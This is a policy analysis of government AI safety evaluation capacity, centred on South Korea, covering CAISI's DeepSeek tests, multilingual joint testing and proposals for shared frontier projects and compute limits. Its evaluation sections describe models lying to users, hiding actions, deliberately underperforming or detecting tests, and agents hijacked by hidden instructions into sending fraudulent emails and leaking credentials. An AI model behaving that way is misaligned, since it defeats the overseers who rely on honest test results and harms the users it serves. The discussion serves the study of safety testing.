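A government that makes safety testing a condition of funding needs people to do the tests. South Korea's AI Safety Institute had six technical evaluators in September 2026, compared with 34 in the United States and 200 in Britain, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). The counts may not cover exactly the same jobs, but that is unlikely to explain a more than thirtyfold gap between Britain and South Korea. Edaily also found that the Korean institute had much less money and computing power than its counterparts in Britain, the United States and Japan.

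### What a safety evaluation involves

Some tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* looks for risks such as models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that could get around human oversight. To test hacking skill, evaluators give a model a simulated network or a program with a known flaw, along with software tools and a token limit, and count how often it succeeds. A failure shows only that the model failed with those tools and that limit, so evaluators have to work hard to get its best performance.

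Building such a test takes security engineers or biologists, but rerunning it can be cheap. Runs of the simulated network attack at Britain's AISI cost $46 each.

Safeguard tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, first when a user asks plainly and then when the user tries a jailbreak. For models with open weights, evaluators should also retrain a copy to stop refusing and test what it can do, because attackers can do the same.

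In behaviour tests, evaluators check whether a model does things nobody asked it to do, such as lying to its user or hiding its actions. They might give an agent a task that it can finish faster by breaking a rule, then check whether it does so and whether it admits it. The results are hard to interpret because a model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. Its written reasoning or the activity inside its network may show that it recognised the test, but for a closed model only the developer can provide full access to either.

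The times in this table are rough estimates for a team that already has the test software.

| Test | Staff | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Security engineers, biologists, chemists | The model with its safeguards off | Weeks |
| Safeguards | A few engineers | An ordinary account; the weights, if the developer will publish them | Days |
| Behaviour | Researchers who can read long transcripts | Full reasoning and, ideally, the weights | Weeks to months |

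### The public testers

Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it. Testing before release is more useful, but it needs the developer's consent or a law requiring it.

By August, South Korea's institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, all after release, and had no legal channel for early access, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). Britain's institute, by contrast, received an OpenAI model before release and tested it on a simulated company network. In two of ten attempts, the model completed an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

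Five companies give CAISI in the United States early access to their models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. At a White House meeting on 4 August, officials and companies discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with new closed models and exempting open-weight models. If South Korea copied that exemption, its scheme would not cover most of its national models.

| Place | Power to require tests | Staff or budget | Access before release | Published results on national models |
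|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None; developers volunteer | 200 evaluators | Yes | Chinese models |
| US | None in general; developers volunteer | 34 evaluators | Yes, from five companies | Chinese models |
| EU | Yes, since August 2026 | No comparable figure | None reported | None known |
| South Korea | None before release | 6 evaluators | Agreed with Kakao | Kakao's Kanana |
| Japan | None | More than South Korea | None reported | None known |
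| India | None | No figure | None reported | None known |
| Canada | None | 50 million Canadian dollars over five years | None reported | None known |
| China | Assessments of some public services | No figure | For those services | Some, from a state-backed laboratory |

India announced its safety institute in January 2025 and divides the work among universities and other partners. China has no single equivalent, but its AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, represents several Chinese research bodies abroad. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models and concluded that none had crossed its "red lines" for severe risk.

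South Korea's science ministry told Money Today that public bodies rarely publish evaluations of commercial models. It counted only two British cases, both joint projects with the United States, and none in Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France or Australia. The British count is too low, because AISI had also published its own results on Claude Mythos Preview in April. Still, neither Canada's AI safety institute nor the EU's AI Office is known to have published a safety evaluation of Cohere's or Mistral's models.

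The Korean institute's one published evaluation covered Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. The model did better on various safety tests than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both of the older models came out in mid-2024, about a year and a half before, so they were a low standard for comparison. Kanana has only about 10 billion parameters, and Kakao was not in the national contest.

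On 28 September 2026 Kakao agreed to let the institute test its language models before and after deployment, and later its agents. 심 reports in *카카오, 인공지능안전연구소와 AI 안전성 평가 체계 구축* that the company will supply the models and the computing infrastructure, and that the two will agree on how much to publish. This is South Korea's first known arrangement for testing before release. But the institute will find it hard to report bad results, because it needs the company's computers to run the tests and the company's agreement to publish them.

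### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

The most detailed government evaluations of models from outside the United States are American. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies.

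CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

Another test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads while working for its user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and handed over login details. A ministry that adapts a foreign open-weight model for its own staff should run this test, because if its agents read letters from the public, some of those letters will come from attackers.

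CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 covered capability and cost but not safeguards, so a government cannot use it to determine whether DeepSeek had fixed the weaknesses found in 2025. It is still a good example of careful measurement. CAISI ran the model on rented chips with the developer's recommended settings, then reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It also gave every model the same token limits and agent software.

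To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θ, each task j has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model has a 50 percent chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to all the results at once, giving each of five fields equal weight. It then compared V4 Pro's ability with those of earlier American models to calculate its lag of eight months.

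The formula's single ability score can hide a model's weakness in one subject, because the formula assumes that a task that is hard for one model is hard for all of them. V4 Pro solved 96 or 97 percent of the problems in each of three mathematics sets but an estimated 32 percent of the hacking challenges, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5. Its overall score falls somewhere between its mathematics and hacking results, so someone worried about cyberattacks needs the hacking score.

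CAISI is independent of DeepSeek but tied to American industrial policy. The White House directed it to evaluate Chinese models in the AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates". It would be very useful for an institute in a country without a competing product to repeat the hijacking measurement.

### Joint tests across languages

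The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could provide such second opinions. It links institutes in Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to UK AISI (2026). Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain coordinates the network. India and China are not members.

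The network's second joint exercise, in 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The participants tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Korean, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. People and a language model both graded the answers.

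The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the grading model. Unreliable grading is a problem for small institutes, which can afford large tests only if the grading is automatic. A national model that refuses a request in English may comply in Hindi, and an evaluator who can't read Hindi may not notice.

A third exercise, published in July 2025, moved on to agents. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another covered cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). UK AISI says the aim was to build common best practices for testing agents. The exercises therefore improved the tests but did not certify any model as safe.

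Local tests fill some of the remaining gaps. *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that KT and Korea University built a test with 14,135 samples, covering general risks as well as Korean problems such as rental fraud, and ran it on 12 models. In Japan, developers and researchers are building a shared safety benchmark, now under the country's safety institute. In *JAI-Trust*, 関根 (2026) justifies this shared work on the grounds that it is difficult, or dishonest, for developers to grade their own models.

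### What developers publish about safety

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks within limits they had set. Four more companies joined later. The signatories include Mistral, Cohere, Naver, Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute.

Many signatories did not follow through. By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with a published framework, including Naver and Cohere but not Mistral or Z.ai. That month, the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded eight companies on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best grade, a C+.

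| Developer | Signed the Seoul commitments | Framework in METR's count | Future of Life Institute grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | Not graded |
| Naver | Yes | Yes | Not graded |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Not graded |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D |
| DeepSeek | No | No | D |
| Alibaba | No | No | D− |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | Not graded |
| LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Motif | No | No | Not graded |
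| Sarvam AI | No | No | Not graded |

Of the companies in the table that have competed in South Korea's contest, only Naver has signed or published anything of this kind, and it is no longer competing.

A framework sets out what a developer promises to do with future models, while a system card reports test results for a particular model, ideally including the poor ones. National developers more often publish technical reports about training, or a few favourable figures such as Mistral's refusal rate for Large 4. A government that funds a developer could require a full system card with each release. This would cost little beyond the tests themselves and would let outsiders check the results.

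### Safety in South Korea's 100 points

South Korea measured safety in its contest but gave it few points. In the first round, safety and reliability were two of the five areas in a 10-point benchmark from the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government body. The AI Safety Institute helped assess both, according to Digital Today. If the five areas counted equally, safety was worth 2 of the round's 100 points.

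The NIA benchmark was worth 15 points in the second round. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, lists eight areas, including "safety" and "social safety". Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) lists seven, one of which is safety. If all areas had equal weight, the two safety areas in the first list would be worth 3.75 points together, and the single one in the second would be worth 2.1. The real weights were probably unequal, because Upstage had the highest raw total and SK Telecom the highest converted score. Neither account identifies who ran the safety tests in this round.

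| Team | NIA benchmark (15) | All 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 13.4 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 13.3 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 12.8 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 12.7 | 65.8 |

Even if safety was worth 3.75 points, SK Telecom or Upstage could have scored zero on it and still finished ahead of Motif, which the ministry eliminated. Teams had to meet a minimum standard for independence regardless of their other scores, and Naver was eliminated for not meeting it. The published criteria set no such minimum for safety.

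The experts' 35 points included some further credit for managing risks, and LG did well there. But as evidence of its model's strength in "reliability and safety", OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reports that the model placed ninth worldwide on a test of avoiding false answers. Rarely making things up makes a model more useful to a hospital, but it could also make it more useful to someone building a weapon.

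### When the funder is the judge

South Korea's science ministry has the same conflict of interest in safety testing as in enforcing the AI law, because it would be judging models it has paid for and publicly praised. The AI Safety Institute doesn't remove the conflict, since it belongs to a state research institute that the ministry funds.

The ministry took precautions that make it harder to favour one team over another. It used an outside index for 25 points, checked user panels for conflicts of interest, and dropped the highest and lowest of the ten experts' scores. It also settled the criteria with the teams and announced them before the evaluation, and nobody objected at the time. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said after the first round that officials had worked out the tests and their weights with the competing companies, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, 'K-AI' 2차 평가 재정비…"프롬 스크래치·오픈소스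 기준 손본다* (2026). Working with the companies this way is reasonable for a competition, but it is a bad way to choose safety tests, because the ministry and all the teams share an interest in making Korean models look good, and the precautions don't address that interest.

*모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (이, 2026) reports that Motif had bought a dataset related to the outside index. The company said it had not trained its model specifically to raise the score, and nobody has established any wrongdoing. But when a test counts toward the evaluation, every team has a reason to train for it. A safety test with a fixed set of public questions would create the same incentive, so evaluators need to keep some questions private and replace them regularly.

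Publishing the scores helped more than the ministry expected. The ministry first withheld them, saying that disclosure after the first round had stigmatised some companies. It then released the top scores in each category, and released the rest after Motif asked and the other teams agreed. Motif could then make the specific complaint that the public panel may have favoured well-known companies if it knew which company had made each model.

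서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, reports that academics and industry experts have called for the third round to include more outside evaluations, reproducible measures, and a record of exactly which version of each model the evaluators used. These changes would suit safety tests too. The ministry could go further by making safety a minimum standard, as it did with independence, and letting the institute publish its findings without anyone's permission.

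The institute would need more money to do this well. The ministry's proposed 2027 budget allocated over 6 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won to safety and trust, a 224-fold difference (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). The ministry estimates that renting 1,000 chips for one contestant for six months costs about 40 billion won, which is more than the whole safety budget.

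### Testing many developers

If a full evaluation took four specialists one month, South Korea's six evaluators could complete 18 a year. If each of the 21 projects that CNAS counts as training from scratch released two models a year, there would be 42 to test, not counting Chinese and American models or the many adapted ones.

**Shared tests** would save each institute from building its own. They would also make results comparable, and an institute in Nairobi or Seoul could add languages that its partners don't speak. But a test known to ten institutes is more likely to leak into training data, and any flaw in it would affect all their results. Governments will also refuse to share some tests, especially those that contain real information about weapons. The network's members could share software and methods while each keeps its own questions private.

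**Mutual recognition** means that one country accepts another's test results. If the network's ten members each tested the same 42 models, they would carry out 420 evaluations a year, but accepting each other's results would reduce that to 42, or about four each. Medicines regulators in the EU and the United States already rely on each other's factory inspections. But they have inspection powers that most AI institutes lack, and a factory changes more slowly than a model. A test result applies to one version of a model with one set of safeguards, so a small update can make it out of date.

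The other difficulty is that countries might not trust each other's tests of their own models. South Korea might not want to rely on French tests of Mistral, and France might not want to rely on Korean tests of a developer that the Korean government partly owns. A rule that no institute leads the evaluation of its own country's model would help. It would also give smaller institutes access to models that they could never demand themselves, although developers would have to trust a foreign government with unreleased weights. The rule would not cover China, whose open-weight models matter most for misuse, unless Chinese developers joined or institutes kept testing their models after release.

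**Priority by capability** would focus testing on the new models that could add the most danger. Every model would get a day or two of automated tests, and only those close to or ahead of the best open model would get the full evaluation. If eight of the 42 qualified, even South Korea's six evaluators could manage them. However, a quick test can miss a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at, say, fraud in Korean. Some models might also score below their ability, either because the developer trained them to or because they detect that they are being tested.

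Testing the most capable models first is still the best place to start, because it needs no treaty and wastes the least time on models that add little risk. Fully evaluating a few randomly chosen lower-scoring models would show how often the quick tests miss something. South Korea's frontier model would qualify for the full evaluation if it meets the programme's goal of competing with the leading Chinese open models. The government has until it signs the contract to demand access to the model before release.

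## Joint projects and agreements among states

Middle powers could go further than sharing safety tests by pooling their money and chips to build one model together, or by seeking an agreement that limits every developer, including those in the United States and China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match either country, but that together they can keep some technological independence. Building a shared model and negotiating limits may conflict, because both could depend on the same source of leverage, the chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need.

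### The Oxford blueprint

The best-known plan for a joint model is a blueprint written in November 2025 by Abecassis and 28 colleagues, including the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They argue that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could feasibly build frontier models and is essential to its members' sovereignty, democratic values, economies and security. Bridge powers, which the blueprint does not list, are countries with real AI talent, data and computing power but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone.

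A large gap in computing power is an obstacle to the first thesis. The blueprint cites an October 2025 count by Epoch AI, in which the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 combined. The count must be incomplete, since Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone two months later was 1.7 million. But it suggests that pooling existing chips would give the partners little of the computing power they need.

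The blueprint therefore proposes research where scale matters less, such as work on new reasoning methods and more reliable models, instead of trying to match American spending. Leicht calls such projects long shots, because a laboratory with far more chips would probably find any new method first.

The blueprint is more optimistic about talent, stating that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This counts any of those researchers with ties to these countries, such as a Canadian who has spent 20 years at Google, so it doesn't show how many would move.

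The blueprint argues for the second thesis by ruling out the alternatives. It says that sellers can withdraw closed models, that open models lag behind and may stop being released, and that a national developer costs too much for one country. This argument holds only for states that need a frontier model, not for those that just want insurance against being cut off.

Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, much as states share the costs of CERN, the European physics laboratory, and receive rights to the model in proportion to their contributions. The project would have a few core sites, not one for each member. Appointed leaders would run the work under the members' oversight. The founding states would decide whether to license the model, offer it as a central service or publish its weights.

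The blueprint gives no total budget, so nobody can check its claim that sharing makes a frontier programme affordable.

It also says that members with different interests would find it harder to withhold the technology from others, and counts this as an advantage. That is probably true for a useful model, but if tests showed that a model could help people make biological weapons, disagreements among members could delay a decision to withhold it.

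### Leicht's coalition

Leicht thinks the likely founding members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have an open invitation, but he expects them to stay aligned with the United States. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without full voting rights.

The developer would be organised like a private company, with a small group of powerful founders. It would take over teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere but discard their structures, because in his view they have failed to reach the frontier. Each government would appoint a senior politician as a "project czar" to deal with the developer and keep bureaucracy away from the researchers.

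| | Oxford blueprint | Leicht's coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Bridge powers, not named | EU, Canada and Australia first |
| Research strategy | New methods that need less scale | The methods American laboratories already use |
| Cost | No total | About $500 billion over four years |
| Protection from US chip controls | None; assumes continued access | Threat to withhold machines and materials |
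| Value if it misses the frontier | Talent, data and infrastructure | Not worth pursuing |

They disagree most on the last row. The blueprint's supporters see starting small as a reasonable way to learn, while Leicht thinks a cheap version would produce another follower that needs subsidies. He presents his plan partly to show what sovereignty would require, and he expects no government to attempt it.

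### Keeping members in

The United States would have good reasons to break up such a coalition. It could offer one member data centres and an exemption from export controls, and Leicht doubts that Britain, for example, would refuse.

His solution is to make members lose a lot if they leave. They would hand over most of their money, staff and facilities at the start, on terms that prevent a defector from taking them back. They would also receive shares they could not cash in early.

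As an invented example, suppose a member still owes $5 billion, its shares would be worth $50 billion if the project succeeded, and it thinks the chance of success is 20 percent. Its shares are then worth an expected $10 billion, or $5 billion after it pays what it owes, so an American offer worth more than $5 billion would tempt it to leave. Shares therefore hold a coalition together only while its members believe in the project. A state that hosts the data centres can also cause trouble whatever it has signed, because the chips are on its soil.

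The United States is already making agreements with the countries Leicht's plan would need. On 15 November 2026, Australia, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed a declaration with the United States on protecting AI supply chains. According to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow.

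According to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), the signatories agreed to protect technologies whose theft or transfer to "hostile actors" would give an adversary a military, intelligence or economic advantage. That wording does not forbid a joint model, but the declaration ties one of Leicht's three founding members, and all three countries he would invite later, more closely to an American-led scheme.

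### The threat to withhold machines

Leicht expects the United States to consider cutting off the project's chip supply. To deter this, the coalition would threaten to withhold goods that American AI depends on. Europe could stop selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Members could also restrict raw materials, and South Korea could withhold memory chips if it joined.

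The threat targets Nvidia as much as the White House. Nvidia needs these supplies to stay in business and wants many customers, so Leicht hopes it would lobby for the project. He admits that Nvidia's influence may not last. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

An American order could stop new chip deliveries in a day, while a European ban on EUV machines would work more slowly. Machines already in factories would keep printing chips, so the ban would at first limit only expansion and repairs. Europe's threat would be much stronger if South Korea also withheld its memory chips, which factories use continuously, but Leicht doubts that South Korea would join. Carrying out the threat would also cost ASML much of its income, and Washington could retaliate because the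 machines contain American parts.

Another problem with Leicht's plan is that it relies on American officials dismissing the project as unlikely to succeed, so that tolerating it seems easier than fighting over supplies. But the project has to convince researchers and parliaments that it is likely to succeed. Washington would also have more reason to stop the project as it got closer to the frontier, and the project would still need new chips then.

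On 16 November the United States announced a rule that favours its own companies. It requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, as HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* explains. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through foreign data centres. It covers Singapore even though Singapore had signed the supply chain declaration the day before.

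### Speed

Leicht thinks the project could produce a model a few months behind the frontier within months of opening its first clusters, and might deploy a frontier model within two years after the project launches. That looks optimistic, since Japan's Noetra needs two years to open a data centre whose chips are newer but only about 1 percent as numerous as Leicht wants.

International projects have a mixed record. The blueprint lists Airbus and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, as precedents. Airbus became a serious rival to Boeing, but ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006 and have still not finished building the reactor. The blueprint acknowledges that copying earlier projects unchanged would be too slow.

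Pooling chips across borders can also slow training, because thousands of chips must repeatedly combine the corrections they have calculated, and long-distance connections are much slower than those inside one building. Developers can reduce the delay by combining results less often. According to the blueprint, this approach has some promise, but putting the chips in one place still gives an advantage.

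### Fewer developers, or one more?

A joint project would reduce the number of developers only if its members gave up their own projects. Leicht proposes buying about half of the existing sector in the member countries. Under the blueprint, national companies would adapt a shared model and build applications on it instead of each training a large model. Neither plan requires governments to cancel their national programmes, and South Korea or France might keep one in case the partnership failed.

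Even if members closed their national programmes, a joint project could make racing worse. If five followers merged into one developer that reached the frontier, there would be four fewer developers, but the leaders would have one more close rival. When each team knows how capable the others are, close rivals matter most in the race model. If the merged project stayed well behind, it would have little effect on the leaders.

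Under the blueprint, a responsible public developer would ideally attract researchers and push others to be more careful. That could happen if members let the project's leaders fall behind when a model seemed unsafe. But if members funded the project mostly because they feared being left behind, its leaders would find a delay hard to explain.

### What countries have agreed so far

The merger of Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha would create the closest thing to a joint developer. The companies announced the plan in April 2026 and signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. Cohere says the combined company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, a research centre in Heidelberg and more than 1,000 employees. On 13 November the deal was in "the final stages of completion", according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026).

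Cohere is much the larger partner. Marchandon reports in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market* that Cohere had $240 million in annual recurring revenue last year, while Aleph Alpha's latest public accounts, for 2023, show less than €1 million. Aleph Alpha had already stopped developing frontier models to concentrate on helping customers use AI, so the merger doesn't remove a frontier competitor. It is better described as a Canadian company expanding into Germany with German money.

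Much of that money comes from the retail group Schwarz, which committed €500 million in April and is leading Cohere's latest funding round. Schwarz's cloud company will supply computing, and the group is building a data centre campus in Germany for up to 100,000 AI chips. Cohere wants to raise up to 7 billion Canadian dollars in the round, in which Canada is also investing, and will spend some of it on training "frontier-level enterprise models" (Cohere, 2026). The full 7 billion would be about 1 percent of Leicht's estimate for a joint frontier developer.

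The merger tests whether a company can serve two governments. Canada will own shares and has required Cohere to stay incorporated in Canada, but much of its computing may be in Germany. If both governments wanted the same chips during an emergency, the merger agreement might not settle which had priority.

At a summit on 30 October, Canada and the EU agreed to work together on the technology behind AI, including computing, data and models, according to the European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026). Cooperation on models falls well short of an agreement to train one. A more concrete step is Canada's entry into EuroHPC, the body that coordinates Europe's shared supercomputers, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG*.

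One of those supercomputers, Jupiter in Germany, has 24,000 graphics processors. If they are as fast as H100s and run at 35 percent of their peak speed, Jupiter could do about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, and none of the scientists who use Jupiter could run their own work on it during that time.

In Europe, OpenEuroLLM already trains open models jointly, though well below the frontier. In Asia, Japan and South Korea are each paying for their own model. The main new commitment they made to each other in November was the American-led declaration, which has working groups on AI adoption, innovation policy, supply chains and security.

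### How many states would have to agree to a limit

For a ban on training runs above a certain size to work, only the states able to exceed that limit would have to agree, so the number of states needed depends on where the limit is set.

The table assumes 90-day runs at 35 percent of peak speed and counts each Rubin chip as three B200s. Most of the clusters are still planned.

| Limit in FLOP | National or European clusters that could exceed it | Parties needed, including the US and China |
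|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Mistral, Sarvam, South Korea's frontier programme, Noetra, an EU gigafactory | 6 |
| 10^26 | South Korea's frontier programme, Noetra, an EU gigafactory | 5 |
| 5 × 10^26 | Noetra (barely), an EU gigafactory | 4 |
| 10^27 | None on its own | 2 |

A strict limit therefore needs more states to sign than a loose one. The counts are minimums, because a state could train for longer or combine several sites. South Korea's planned cluster, for example, could reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about eight months. The table also leaves out the 5-gigawatt campus that the United States and the United Arab Emirates plan to build in Abu Dhabi, which could support far larger runs.

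Each additional party makes agreement harder. If each state independently had a 90 percent chance of accepting a given text, two states would both accept it 81 percent of the time and six would all accept it 53 percent of the time. In practice, states influence each other, and the larger ones can pay a reluctant one to join. But a state whose signature is essential can demand large concessions.

The number of parties would grow over time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year, matching a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in two years. South Korea's planned cluster could then train such a model. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would require the consent of more states.

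### Checking compliance

The growing number of developers complicates verifying an agreement less than negotiating one. Every national programme that has named its planned chips intends to buy them from Nvidia. Inspectors could start with Nvidia's sales records, visit each large data centre and count the chips. Most of the sites would be in the United States and China, regardless of what Japan or Canada built.

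Determining what the chips are doing is harder. In pre-training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, while answering users requires much less traffic between servers, so network equipment could give inspectors some evidence of how the chips are being used. Inspectors could also ask a developer to save copies of a model during training, then repeat a short stretch of the training to check that the declared data and computation produce the next copy.

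Reinforcement learning weakens the first method, because a model generating attempts during training looks much like a model answering customers. The second method would expose trade secrets and works only for training that the developer discloses.

Counting chips also becomes less reliable as China makes more of its own. Nvidia's records don't include Chinese-made chips, and smuggled chips would be missing too. Two parties that distrust each other might accept inspectors from a third country. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for research proposals with about $10 million in funding, suggests that middle powers could serve as neutral verifiers and independent evaluators.

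To supply inspectors, a middle power needs engineers who understand large training runs, and a national programme can train those engineers. But a country with its own frontier developer would no longer be neutral, since its inspectors would see the methods of that developer's competitors.

### What middle powers could propose

Middle powers could agree first not to train models above a set limit and to open their clusters to each other's inspectors. This would hardly reduce the danger today, because their models are behind, but it would let inspectors practise on real data centres and reassure the leading developers that these countries were not about to overtake them during a pause.

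Latin American states set a precedent in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons from their region. All five recognised nuclear powers later promised not to use such weapons against them. AI middle powers might ask for guaranteed access to frontier models, or to the defences built with them, in return for staying below the limit. They could make their promise lapse if the United States and China broke theirs. The comparison is imperfect because a country can benefit from a large AI model every day, so it would lose more by giving one up.

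They could also put pressure on the United States and China. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) sorts possible futures by how fast AI improves and how far the best models stay ahead of cheap alternatives. Control over a supply-chain bottleneck is valuable in almost all of these futures, and most valuable when progress is fast and the gap is large.

ASML's machines are one such bottleneck, and using them to demand safety limits has some of the same weaknesses as using them to protect a joint project. A coalition would also find it hard to do both. Leicht admits that his plan uses up the coalition's leverage in keeping the project alive. If the coalition has promised to keep supplying machines as long as it receives chips, it can't easily threaten to withhold them when American companies move too fast.

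### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started to talk without the middle powers. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), they announced in September 2026 that they would meet by November for what the Trump administration calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on advanced AI. They also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

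Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

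None of these commitments limits the size of a training run or the speed of development. Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A two-party treaty would need the fewest signatures, but the two parties are not yet negotiating one.

Even these modest talks affect countries that are absent. If an American company's agents attacked a Canadian hospital, the incident channel would alert Beijing but not Ottawa. Washington and Beijing could also settle on testing standards that suit large closed models and neglect open-weight models or languages other than English and Chinese. Middle powers that test models together have relevant experience, but China is not in their network.

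### Does a model earn a seat?

Some supporters of national models would say this absence proves that only states that own frontier AI help write its rules. Abecassis and colleagues make a similar claim, that a joint frontier model would turn its members into "rule-makers".

The US–China dialogue fits the claim that having an advanced model earns a state a place in talks, since both countries have leading developers. But they also have large nuclear arsenals and a trade dispute that brought their presidents together three times in 2026, so China might well have been invited even with weaker models. France is absent, although Mistral has built the most advanced model of any middle power, so a model several months behind the frontier has not been enough to secure a place.

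Governments have gained other kinds of influence without a frontier model. The European Commission can fine American developers because they want to sell in its market. Britain's AI Security Institute tests OpenAI's models before release because it has skilled evaluators whom the company is willing to work with. The United States wants the Netherlands in its supply chain declaration, and the obvious reason is Dutch chipmaking machines.

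Nuclear diplomacy also counts against the claim. In 1958 Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, proposed the United Nations resolution that began the process leading to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the treaty's text, so Ireland could put the subject on the agenda but had much less say over the terms. A middle power without a frontier model could probably put AI on the agenda in the same way. To shape the terms, it would need to offer something Washington and Beijing want, and they can already build better models than a country that trails them.
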